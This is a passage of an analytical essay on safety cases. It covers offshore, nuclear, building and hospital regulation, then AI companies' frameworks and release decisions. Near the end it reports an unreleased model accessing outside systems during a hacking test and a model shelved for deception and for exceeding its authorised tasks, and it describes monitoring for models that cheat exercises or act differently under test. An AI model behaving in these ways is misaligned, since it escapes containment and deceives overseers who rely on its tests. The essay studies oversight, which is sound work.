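In Britain, by contrast, HSE accepted 225 cases by the 1995 deadline and refused none. It made many operators promise improvements, and it had also tried to improve the cases before operators submitted them. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, HSE and the industry agreed on 61 priority cases as "exemplars", so that feedback on them would help operators prepare and revise later ones. If this worked, HSE had fewer bad cases to refuse.

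A current British refusal rate would be hard to compare with the Australian one because HSE receives only a summary of each operator's five-yearly review, whereas Australian operators have to submit a revision that NOPSEMA can refuse. Counting refusals is even less helpful for nuclear plants. ONR deals with the same few licensees for decades, and a licensee whose draft meets objections can usually rework it before asking for a formal decision, so no refusal is recorded.

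England has recently extended safety cases to people with much less experience of them. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022. Whoever is responsible for an occupied block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high must now assess the risks of spreading fire and structural failure, take reasonable steps to control them, and write a safety case report. The Building Safety Regulator is telling these people in stages, over several years, to apply for a building assessment certificate, and it considers the report when deciding whether to grant one.

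Oil companies need their safety cases accepted before they start operating, but people already live in these flats, and refusing a certificate does not move them out. The regulator also considers whether the owner has met other duties, such as having a proper strategy for involving residents in safety decisions. Refused certificates therefore need to be broken down by reason, because a single total would count an owner with no strategy for residents the same as an owner with no plan for a combustible wall.

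### How to read a refusal rate

A regulator that refuses 5 safety cases in 100 may be receiving mostly good ones, may have got operators to fix most of the bad ones in draft, or may be accepting nearly all the bad ones. The table gives invented figures for these possibilities, with 100 safety cases in each row. A "bad" case is one that a perfect reviewer would refuse.

| | Bad drafts | Fixed before submission | Refused | Bad cases accepted |
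|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators write good cases | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Regulator corrects drafts in private | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Review is lax | 50 | 0 | 5 | 45 |

The refusal rate is 5% in every row, but under lax review almost half of the 95 accepted cases are bad. About one in 20 accepted cases is bad where the regulator corrects drafts, and one in 95 where the operators wrote good cases to begin with.

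A high refusal rate is somewhat more informative, because it shows that the regulator, in this case NOPSEMA, doesn't accept everything. Yet a regulator could refuse 18% of safety cases at random. Good and bad cases would then both have an 82% chance of acceptance, so acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as if the regulator had refused nothing. Inspectors are obviously not refusing cases at random, but they could be refusing them for incomplete paperwork while missing more dangerous faults.

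Changes in refusal rates over time are just as hard to interpret. NOPSEMA refused 26% of the revisions it decided in the first quarter of 2025 (8 refusals) and 8% in the last (2 refusals). Operators may have learned what NOPSEMA wanted, or its assessors may have become more lenient. With so few refusals, the drop may also have been chance.

In the same year, NOPSEMA completed 35 assessments of environmental submissions and accepted all of them. It seems unlikely that the regulator is much less strict about oil spills than about explosions, so the contrast may have more to do with procedure, such as how many chances an operator gets to amend a document before the final decision.

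The new Australian rules should also make the refusal rate for safety cases harder to interpret. They include a scheme for operators to discuss the safety of a design with NOPSEMA early on. If the scheme works, engineers will fix more problems while changes are still cheap, and NOPSEMA will have less to refuse later. A lower refusal rate might then be mistaken for a sign that the regulator had become less strict.

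### How to find out what reviewers miss

The most direct test is to insert known faults into a real safety case and give it to reviewers who don't know where the faults are. If they find 12 out of 20, they catch about 60% of faults of that kind. Some of the faults should be in the reasoning, and others should be false statements about the plant, such as a mention of a sprinkler that doesn't exist, because a team that is good at finding the first kind may be very bad at finding the second. The experimenters would also need to count false alarms.

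Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would mark which safety arguments in a set were fallacious. The trials would compare participants given the researchers' list of 33 common fallacies with a control group. A regulator could run such a trial on its own assessors, using an old safety case.

Having a second team repeat a review can reveal something even when nobody knows how many faults there are. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in a second catch carry marks. The same sum works for the two readers of the three safety cases. If we count the repeated inference once, one reader found 24 fallacies and the other found 12, of which 5 were the same. So the second reader found 5 of the first reader's 24, or about 21%. If the second reader's 12 were also about 21%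 of all the fallacies in the cases, then

estimated total = 24 × 12 ÷ 5 ≈ 58

The two readers found 31 between them, so by this estimate they missed about 27. The estimate is very rough because it assumes that every fallacy is equally easy to find and that the readers searched independently. If some fallacies were much more obvious than others, both readers would tend to find those, and the true total would be higher than 58. If the readers were alert to different kinds of fallacy, as these two seem to have been, the true total would be lower. Still, a regulator that had two teams review the same few safety cases each year would soon know whether they usually found the same problems.

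Neither method would show how much correction happens in private. To measure that, a regulator would need to keep the drafts, count the submissions operators withdrew, and record which changes they made because of its comments. It would also have to separate changes to the plant from changes to the wording.

Regulators could also learn from failures that are far less serious than accidents. Offshore operators reported 211 failures of safety-critical control measures to NOPSEMA in 2025. For each one, an inspector could check the accepted safety case to see whether it described the control accurately and how reliable the control was expected to be. Anyone who had compared the Nimrod's one-in-a-million estimate with the maintenance records before XV230 took off would have found that the estimate was badly wrong.

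## Whether safety cases make hazardous industries safer

A regulator could catch every bad safety case and still leave its industry no safer, if the good ones changed nothing or if the same money would have prevented more accidents if spent on maintenance. Few people have checked this by looking at outcomes. *Safety Cases*, a research review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, concludes that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three work on safety cases, and they warn that their community risks a "crisis of legitimacy". Researchers seldom understate the evidence for their own field, so this conclusion deserves more weight than it would coming from a critic like Leveson.

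Habli and colleagues use "value" to mean *net* value, which is a demanding standard. HSE estimated what the offshore regulations had cost by the end of 1995, and its figure works out to between £5 million and £6 million for each of the 225 installations whose safety cases it had accepted. An operator could have spent that money on other safety measures, such as a lot of corrosion inspection. Habli and colleagues found almost no research comparing these two uses of the money, and they describe the published accounts of successful big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

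Weak evidence that safety cases help doesn't show that they have no benefit, and the evidence for the alternatives is no stronger. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that little is known about whether the standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean. Critics who want regulators to replace safety cases with such standards are proposing to swap one untested method for another.

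### Asking the specialists

NASA has funded two studies of assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases and similar arguments about security and other properties. In *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill described twelve uses from a range of fields and reviewed how people evaluate such cases. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they investigated whether the method succeeds by examining published case studies, interviewing specialists and testing seven claims that supporters make. Winstead (2025) summarises their verdicts in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*.

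| What supporters claim about assurance cases | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded, on history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easily substantiated |
| They allocate responsibility better | Appears well backed |
| They organise information better | True, but the rigour can make them hard to read |
| They cope with modern certification problems | Largely well supported, especially for complex or new technology |
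| They are an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

None of the seven claims is that assurance cases reduce accidents, so the endorsement is weaker than it looks. The first comes closest, but it is hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that a failed case was in an unsuitable setting. Habli and colleagues also object that the findings rest entirely on literature and on interviewees' accounts of their own work, and that little of the literature is systematic.

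Specialists can see whether a safety case organises information well, so their opinion on that is useful, but they are much less able to see whether it prevents disasters. Major accidents are so rare that most engineers would go through a career without one whether or not safety cases helped, and they would probably speak well of the method either way.

Habli and colleagues want researchers to study *how* a safety case is supposed to work. For example, an engineer writing the argument might find a contradiction and tell the designers, who then change their minds about the system and alter it. Researchers could observe each of these steps without waiting for an accident. They might learn that the process works only when the engineers expect a regulator to read the case closely, or that designers ignore a safety team they consider junior.

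Habli and colleagues see little point in testing whether safety cases have any effect, because they certainly have one: they use money that could have been spent on something else. Habli and colleagues would instead test rival theories about those effects against each other, including unflattering ones. For instance, many researchers treat the manual work of writing a safety case as a defect that software should remove, but if that work is what makes engineers understand their system, automating it would remove the benefit.

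Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software. Some projects would write a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, some would keep a detailed log of hazards, and others would supply the records that the usual aviation software standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well each group understood the ways its software could contribute to a hazard, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would do very little to make a conventional braking system safer, but would reduce accidents and incidents with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If that is right, an average across all systems would hide the benefit for systems like the taxiing software.

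### Six industries

Habli and Kelly had earlier contributed to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which compares British practice in cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. In early 2011, specialists in each industry carried out a rapid review of its literature. Two other experts checked each review, and the results were discussed at a workshop. This is a reasonable way to collect what people in each industry think they have learned, but it can't show how safety cases affect safety if nobody in the industry has measured that.

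The six industries adopted safety cases because stating the reasons for believing a system safe seemed obviously better than leaving them unstated, not because of evidence that safety cases work. Where people had looked for an effect, the results were inconclusive. An official evaluation of the rules for onshore chemical sites, which require a similar document, found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. Safety cases came to the railways in 1994, together with privatisation, and serious train accidents per mile kept falling at about the same rate as before. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to sustain the trend through the upheaval. They may have, but the trend would also have continued if safety cases had done nothing and privatisation had done no harm.

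Manufacturers certify airliners without safety cases, and airliners have extremely low accident rates, so an industry can become very safe by other means. But aviation also has a huge number of flights to learn from, and the designers of a new kind of chemical plant have no such record.

Sujan and colleagues take seriously the criticism that safety cases encourage a "tick-box" approach, and they found examples in several industries. Some car makers' safety cases were bulky files that did little more than comply with the letter of the standard. In the defence industry, some teams had focused on the safety argument when they should have been working on the equipment. Reports on chemical sites often ran to several hundred pages.

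Sujan and colleagues write that it would be hard to argue that reviewing hazards at chemical sites could do anything but good. But they also ask whether writing the report sometimes distracts people from running the plant. They cite a study of the oil and gas industry in Australia and New Zealand that found the safety case was still accepted as the most effective approach despite its shortcomings. Like most of the favourable evidence, this finding is about people's opinions of safety cases.

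### Nine hospitals

The most detailed study of people writing safety cases comes from British hospitals, which had hardly used them. From 2011 to 2016, the Safer Clinical Systems programme asked clinical teams to write a safety case for a *pathway*, the route a patient takes through part of their care. One team chose prescribing for patients with an acute illness, and another chose the handover from daytime to out-of-hours staff. Eight hospital sites took part at first, seven in England and one in Scotland. Five continued into a second phase, and a ninth site joined them.

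For *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) conducted 143 interviews, including 15 with executives and board members, and observed the teams for more than 850 hours. They also analysed the 13 safety cases that the teams finished. A fourteenth was expected, but one site struggled and never produced its second-phase case. The main texts ran from 14 to 40 pages, and the teams typically identified about 22 hazards each.

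Staff mostly came to value the work. They mapped each pathway from end to end, talked to colleagues about what they really did, and found dangers that nobody had noticed. One participant said they had worked in a hospital for years without realising that "people did" some of the things the mapping revealed. This supports the claim that people learn by writing a safety case themselves. It is better evidence than the offshore managers' recollections because the researchers watched it happen.

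The teams were much less successful at showing that anything was safe. No team could support an unambiguous claim of safety with a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether it had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Several listed what they had done instead of saying how safe the pathway now was. One reported 99 ways its pathway could fail and said the pathway needed a radical redesign.

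Lack of skill explains some of this, since clinicians had to learn hazard analysis on top of their normal jobs and found the writing difficult. But many of the dangers came from staff shortages or from computer systems that didn't work together, which ward teams couldn't fix. Some teams therefore used the safety case to ask for help. A participant said that one team "very bravely went to the board" and told it that their processes were unsafe.

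Boards often couldn't fix these problems either. They also had to choose between addressing a hazard that a safety case predicted and one that had already hurt somebody. A senior leader compared this choice to councils waiting for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing. Another worried that money would go to whichever pathway had a safety case, while worse problems elsewhere had nobody to write them up. A hospital has hundreds of pathways, and nobody would read a safety case for each one.

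In one respect the hospitals did better than Greenblatt expects AI companies to do, because teams wrote down that their care was not safe. They could do this since no regulator was going to close the ward, but that also meant nobody had to act on what they wrote. Liberati and colleagues caution that their study doesn't show what would happen if a regulator required safety cases.

It also can't show whether patients were safer, because the records of care and outcomes were too poor. Statistical checks did not support some of the improvements that teams claimed.

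### The North Sea before and after

British offshore platforms ought to provide a better test, because the whole industry had to adopt safety cases within about three years. Baily reported in Oil & Gas Journal that HSE's 1995 evaluation estimated the regime had reduced average individual risk, a worker's chance of being killed, by about 70%.

However, HSE's figure of a 70% fall in deaths came from a sample of the operators' own risk calculations, not from a count of deaths. HSE produced it before most platforms had operated for long under an accepted case. If an operator had moved the living quarters away from the gas plant, the fall in its calculated risk probably reflected a real improvement. But such calculations can be badly wrong, as the Nimrod's were, and the companies making them had just spent a great deal of money on reducing the calculated risk.

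Deaths on British offshore platforms are hard to use as evidence of whether safety cases make the industry safer, because 167 people died in one night on Piper Alpha in 1988, and no British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. Any period that leaves out 1988 will look much safer than one that includes it, whether or not safety cases were required.

Suppose, for illustration, that without safety cases such a disaster would happen once every 20 years on average. Britain would still have a 22% chance of going 30 years without one. If safety cases cut the rate by 70%, the reduction HSE estimated for individual risk, the chance would be 64%. Thirty years without such a disaster is therefore about 2.9 times as likely with a reduction of that size as with no reduction. This is moderate evidence that something made platforms safer, but it would equally support any other change after 1988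 that could have reduced the risk as much.

Oil and gas leaks are far more common than disasters, and the Piper Alpha disaster began with a leak. Energy Voice reported that a study led by Aberdeen University academics found a "significant industry-wide decline" in these leaks between 1995 and 2011, after controlling for other factors. The academics had observed that very little empirical work connected the reforms after Piper Alpha with better safety.

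Their result makes it harder to claim that the reforms achieved nothing. But the data start in 1995, when operators were getting the last of the initial safety cases accepted, so the result doesn't compare the years before the 1992 regulations with the years after. Statistical controls can allow for differences between platforms, but they can't separate the effect of the safety case from the effect of anything else that affected all the platforms at about the same time.

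Much else was changing offshore besides the introduction of safety cases. In 1989 ministers required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines, which can keep a pipeline from feeding a fire. In 1991 HSE took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, whose inspectors Lord Cullen had criticised. The government was also carrying out the rest of Cullen's recommendations. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* reports that the regulator later set targets for reducing the more serious leaks, while ageing equipment and cost cutting tended to increase leaks. A platform with new valves, a new inspector and a new safety case may well leak less, but the leak figures can't show which of the three caused the reduction.

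Researchers at the time may have missed a better test than the totals for the whole industry. HSE accepted the 225 cases over more than two years, so researchers could have compared leaks on platforms that already had an accepted case with leaks on those still waiting. The comparison would have needed care, because HSE and the industry had chosen some cases to go first, and operators often made repairs before acceptance.

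### The argument in America

The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout heard evidence about British and Norwegian regulation and, as Hopkins recounts, strongly recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case.

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued against adopting safety cases in the United States. The British keep safety cases confidential, so only company officials, regulators and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives can see a complete one. Steinzor thought this secrecy and the amount of risk British regulators tolerate were incompatible with American law. According to her paper *Lessons from the North Sea*, the American regulator had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or about 60 facilities per inspector, and would need many times more people to run a safety case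 regime.

These are good reasons to doubt that a safety case would have worked in the Gulf in 2011, but they don't show that safety cases fail where a government funds them. Congress could have hired more inspectors, and a regulator can publish safety cases if the law lets it. Steinzor's evidence about results is more damaging. A British study found alarming neglect of the equipment that keeps North Sea platforms safe, many years after every operator was first required to have an accepted safety case. This suggests that some operators had taken responsibility for their hazards only on paper.

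Even so, neglect in the North Sea doesn't show that the American system was better. Showing that would require comparing the two on the same measure, and the Gulf and the North Sea differ in weather, the age of their platforms, the work being done and which accidents companies have to report. Two regions are too few to allow for all these differences. Deepwater Horizon and Piper Alpha both happened under prescriptive rules, but neither disaster on its own shows that safety cases work better.

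### What would settle it

The most convincing test would introduce safety cases at different sites at different times, in random order. In each period, researchers could compare the sites that had started with those still waiting, since a new law or a fall in the oil price would affect both groups alike. The waiting sites should spend a similar sum on other safety work. Otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of safety cases from the effect of spending more on safety.

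Researchers should also choose the outcomes before they start. A hospital team in the Safer Clinical Systems programme might track up to 13 measures. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of showing a "significant" change by luck, at least one would do so about 49% of the time.

For major accidents, though, the test would take centuries. Suppose an installation without a safety case averages one major accident every 1,000 years, and a safety case halves that rate. Researchers would need roughly 50 accidents among installations without safety cases, and 25 among an equal number with them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 100 installations in each group, that many accidents would take about 500 years to occur.

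If the same installations each had a serious leak every two years, the researchers would have enough leaks after one year. But halving the number of leaks may not halve the number of disasters, and Sujan and colleagues note that the petrochemical industry was still looking for indicators of which sites were most vulnerable to a major accident. Leak counts also depend on people reporting leaks, so a safety case that made a crew more conscientious could make its platform look worse, though automatic gas detectors would help.

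Habli and colleagues doubt that companies would pay for such trials, since managers are unlikely to approve two kinds of assurance for the same project. They expect to learn more from observing single projects closely. A regulator could make a comparison more easily, because it often has to introduce a new requirement gradually anyway. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received more than 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. It then asked for assurance cases for these pumps but not for other devices. This could have allowed a useful comparison, but when Sujan and colleagues wrote in 2016, the agency had published nothing on whether incidents had fallen.

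England's tall blocks of flats offer another chance to study this, because the Building Safety Regulator is calling them in for assessment in stages. Researchers could compare assessed buildings with those still waiting to find out whether the regulator's review affects, for example, how quickly owners repair fire doors. They could not learn whether writing the report makes a difference, since every owner has to write one. The comparison would be much fairer if the regulator randomly chose the order for at least some of the buildings it has not yet called.

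## What AI companies use safety cases for

If HSE refuses to accept an oil platform's safety case, the operator cannot legally run the platform. Apart from some recent legal duties, AI companies write their own rules about when they need a safety case, who judges it and what happens if it falls short. One test of such a rule is what the company would have done if the case had fallen short. If it would have trained or released the model anyway, the decision did not depend on the case, though the case may still have taught staff something or informed the public.

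### Anthropic's promise of an affirmative case

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company revised the policy in October 2024 using ideas from safety case methods. It had previously relied on tests chosen in advance, which could miss new dangers or give warnings too early. The revised policy required it to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each *capability threshold*, a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards.

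Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required the company to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, and to strengthen the safeguards, if it could not make that case. Anthropic also promised a fuller affirmative case, in effect a safety case, for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This would identify the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level, with evidence about the model's abilities, alignment and monitoring.

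Putting the burden of proof on developers can change what they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gave new models stronger protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to an international review of the evidence on AI risks. Nobody had shown that the models could do this, so a rule that required proof of danger would have let the companies release them with the old safeguards. Anthropic's rule therefore passes the decision test here, though the test was fairly easy because the company could still sell the product after adding protections.

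### From a condition to a report

Version 3.0, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It dropped the promised affirmative case and the language that had implied Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now publishes industry-wide recommendations, under which any developer of a sufficiently dangerous model should make a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

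Anthropic has replaced its old promises with a risk report, published every three to six months. Each report covers all released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It must describe the threats, evidence and safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. These reports can closely resemble safety cases. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, two of them split into sub-claims, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is one of the outside assessments.

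AI companies' safety cases are much less closely tied to decisions than an oil platform's safety case is. A risk report mostly covers models already in use. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it determines that a model it uses only internally is riskier, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff could be working with the model for weeks before outsiders see the argument. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The policy doesn't set a level of risk at which they must stop.

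Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. In the first, it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match their overall reduction of risk. Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless company, when the pressure to go ahead would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

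The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms would normally give developers a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

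Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models would impose much of the same risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. British regulators would not accept an oil platform on the grounds that the one next to it was just as dangerous. But closing one platform does not make the next more dangerous, whereas Anthropic thinks that one AI company stopping could make the others more dangerous.

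### Whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise

The company's defence is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund report a second reason from the company in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

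Some people felt misled. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund point out that the old promise always had an escape clause. In the first version it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor who was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it considerably, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. The clause was in a footnote, though, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

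Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they conclude that honesty about this is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public row, and keeping it would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious. A report that rates the risk as too high but justifies release anyway would attract much less attention.

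Incentives deserve more weight than they usually get, because they affect how much a reader can learn from a company's report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has to pause whenever it reports a high risk. It might then report a low risk for 95% of its safe models and 70% of its dangerous ones, because staff look for reasons to avoid a pause. A low-risk report would be about 1.4 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If the company can go ahead whatever it reports, it might report a low risk for still 95% of its safe models but only 20% of its dangerous ones, which raises the ratio to 4.75. Readers would learn far more from the second company's reports, but that company would keep using all its dangerous models.

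Anthropic still has to reassure customers, investors and regulators, so its reports are unlikely to be that candid. It also could have kept more pressure on itself. Williams and Freund suggest it could have required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level, or guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its published safety goals. Neither measure would have required it to fall behind a careless competitor.

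Anthropic's risk reports also bind it only loosely. The company promises either to keep its practices in line with a report or to record noteworthy changes, usually in the next report, whereas the law requires an offshore operator to follow its accepted safety case. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

### Google DeepMind's release rule

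Google DeepMind has a more definite use for safety cases. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Under the February 2025 version, a governance body must judge the safety case adequate before the company makes a model at one of these levels generally available. In September 2025, the company announced that it would also review safety cases before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

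As written, this rule passes the decision test, because it bars the release of a model without an adequate case. But the company appoints the people who decide whether a case is adequate. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on the online forum LessWrong, quotes a related rule under which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the plan for dealing with a model that has triggered an early alert. The examples it gives are all councils within Google or Google DeepMind. Outsiders would learn that a council had rejected a safety case only if the company chose to announce it.

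The argument Google DeepMind published about Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming doesn't establish how the rule works in practice, because the outside reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the argument to decide on release. A company can have a strict rule for one set of safety cases and publish a different set as research. Readers need to know which kind they are reading, and the company could easily say so.

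### OpenAI's north star

OpenAI's main policy is its Preparedness Framework, which the company still described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models under the framework and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody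 designed.

According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines say that documentation should cover how training avoids teaching the model bad habits, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. For example, developers should look for exercises that a model can pass by cheating, and track whether it recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them. They should also keep records of what the model does in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

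A different team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it. The report is close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and writing it would give at least one person the job Leveson wants engineers to do. The documentation then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

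Three vetoes protect much better if the three people examine different evidence. Suppose each leader has a 50% chance of noticing that a safety case is bad. If their chances are independent, a bad case gets past all three only one time in eight. If all three rely on the same mistaken test, it could get past them half the time. Four organisations similarly relied on one nail test of the Boeing 787's battery. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the claims, which could help. They also make the leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case, including in performance reviews. This gives the leader good reason to take the case seriously, but also to hope that the dissenting report finds nothing.

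Some of the recommended rules would stop training without anyone having to judge an argument. If nobody responded to a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically. OpenAI would also have a plan for pausing every relevant run if it discovered something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. An obligation to use that plan would tie the safety case to decisions about training more closely than anything in Anthropic's policy does. But OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

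### What stopped OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on important models in 2026, and those decisions are the best evidence so far about what can make an AI company hold back. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. OpenAI wanted to strengthen its safeguards and was also rewriting its safety rules. The incident drove this decision, and nobody needed a written safety case to see that the containment had failed.

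At the end of September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI based its decision on a test result, judged against a standard it had set for itself. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

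There was another pause at about the same time. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI announced it had paused training of its newest models the same day that news of the safety-case guidelines came out. The stated reason was a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly, so incidents seem to have driven this pause too. The guidelines may have been part of the company's response to the same incidents, but they can't have caused the pause if OpenAI was only starting to apply them.

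None of these decisions came from a safety case, but that doesn't show that safety cases are useless. A safety case for GPT-6.1 Astra would have relied on the same alignment tests, and the bad results would have made it fail. But a bad result can stop a release with very little argument. The argument matters when a model passes, since somebody has to explain why the tests would have caught a dangerous model. We would learn much more about the role of safety cases if a model passed all its tests and a company still held it back because the case for trusting those tests was weak, but neither the shelving nor the pauses were decisions of that kind.

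OpenAI's decisions to give up a planned release and delay its largest run while its competitors carried on count somewhat against Greenblatt's pessimism about companies stopping on their own. Both decisions were expensive, and a company that didn't care about safety would have been less likely to make them, so they are better signals than a published policy. They still fall far short of what Greenblatt had in mind, which was a company stopping for as long as it took to show that a far more powerful model was safe. OpenAI also acted after an embarrassing incident, when even careless companies have reason to look careful. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection from research through to release, and the company said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

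Some people who want AI development to slow down don't want the slowdown to depend on safety cases. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, considers a scheme in which outside auditors can halt a company's development if its safety case doesn't convince them. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. A scheme that only blocks dangerous releases would also not stop a spy from stealing the recipe for an unreleased model.

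Westover would prefer a limit that applies immediately, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. Like the rule requiring mines to have two shafts, this is a prescriptive rule, and an inspector could check it without understanding the model. It is also a better signal than a promise to stop later, because the company has already given up some speed. Its weakness is that somebody must eventually decide when to lift the limit, which requires an argument that going faster has become safe. Westover accepts this and wants researchers to use the time to develop a science of risk assessment.

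### How many companies do this

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, as well as the three leading developers. Bengio and colleagues found that several leading developers referred to safety cases in their frameworks, often as a way to justify the safeguards they would use once a model reached a given level of capability. But the researchers describe the use of safety cases as limited and inconsistent, and say experts still disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

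They also cite an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of 20 organisations that had reported on their practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Most of the organisations combined measurements with expert judgment. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls made a difference in practice. These organisations had agreed to describe how they manage risk, so the rest of the industry is probably no better.

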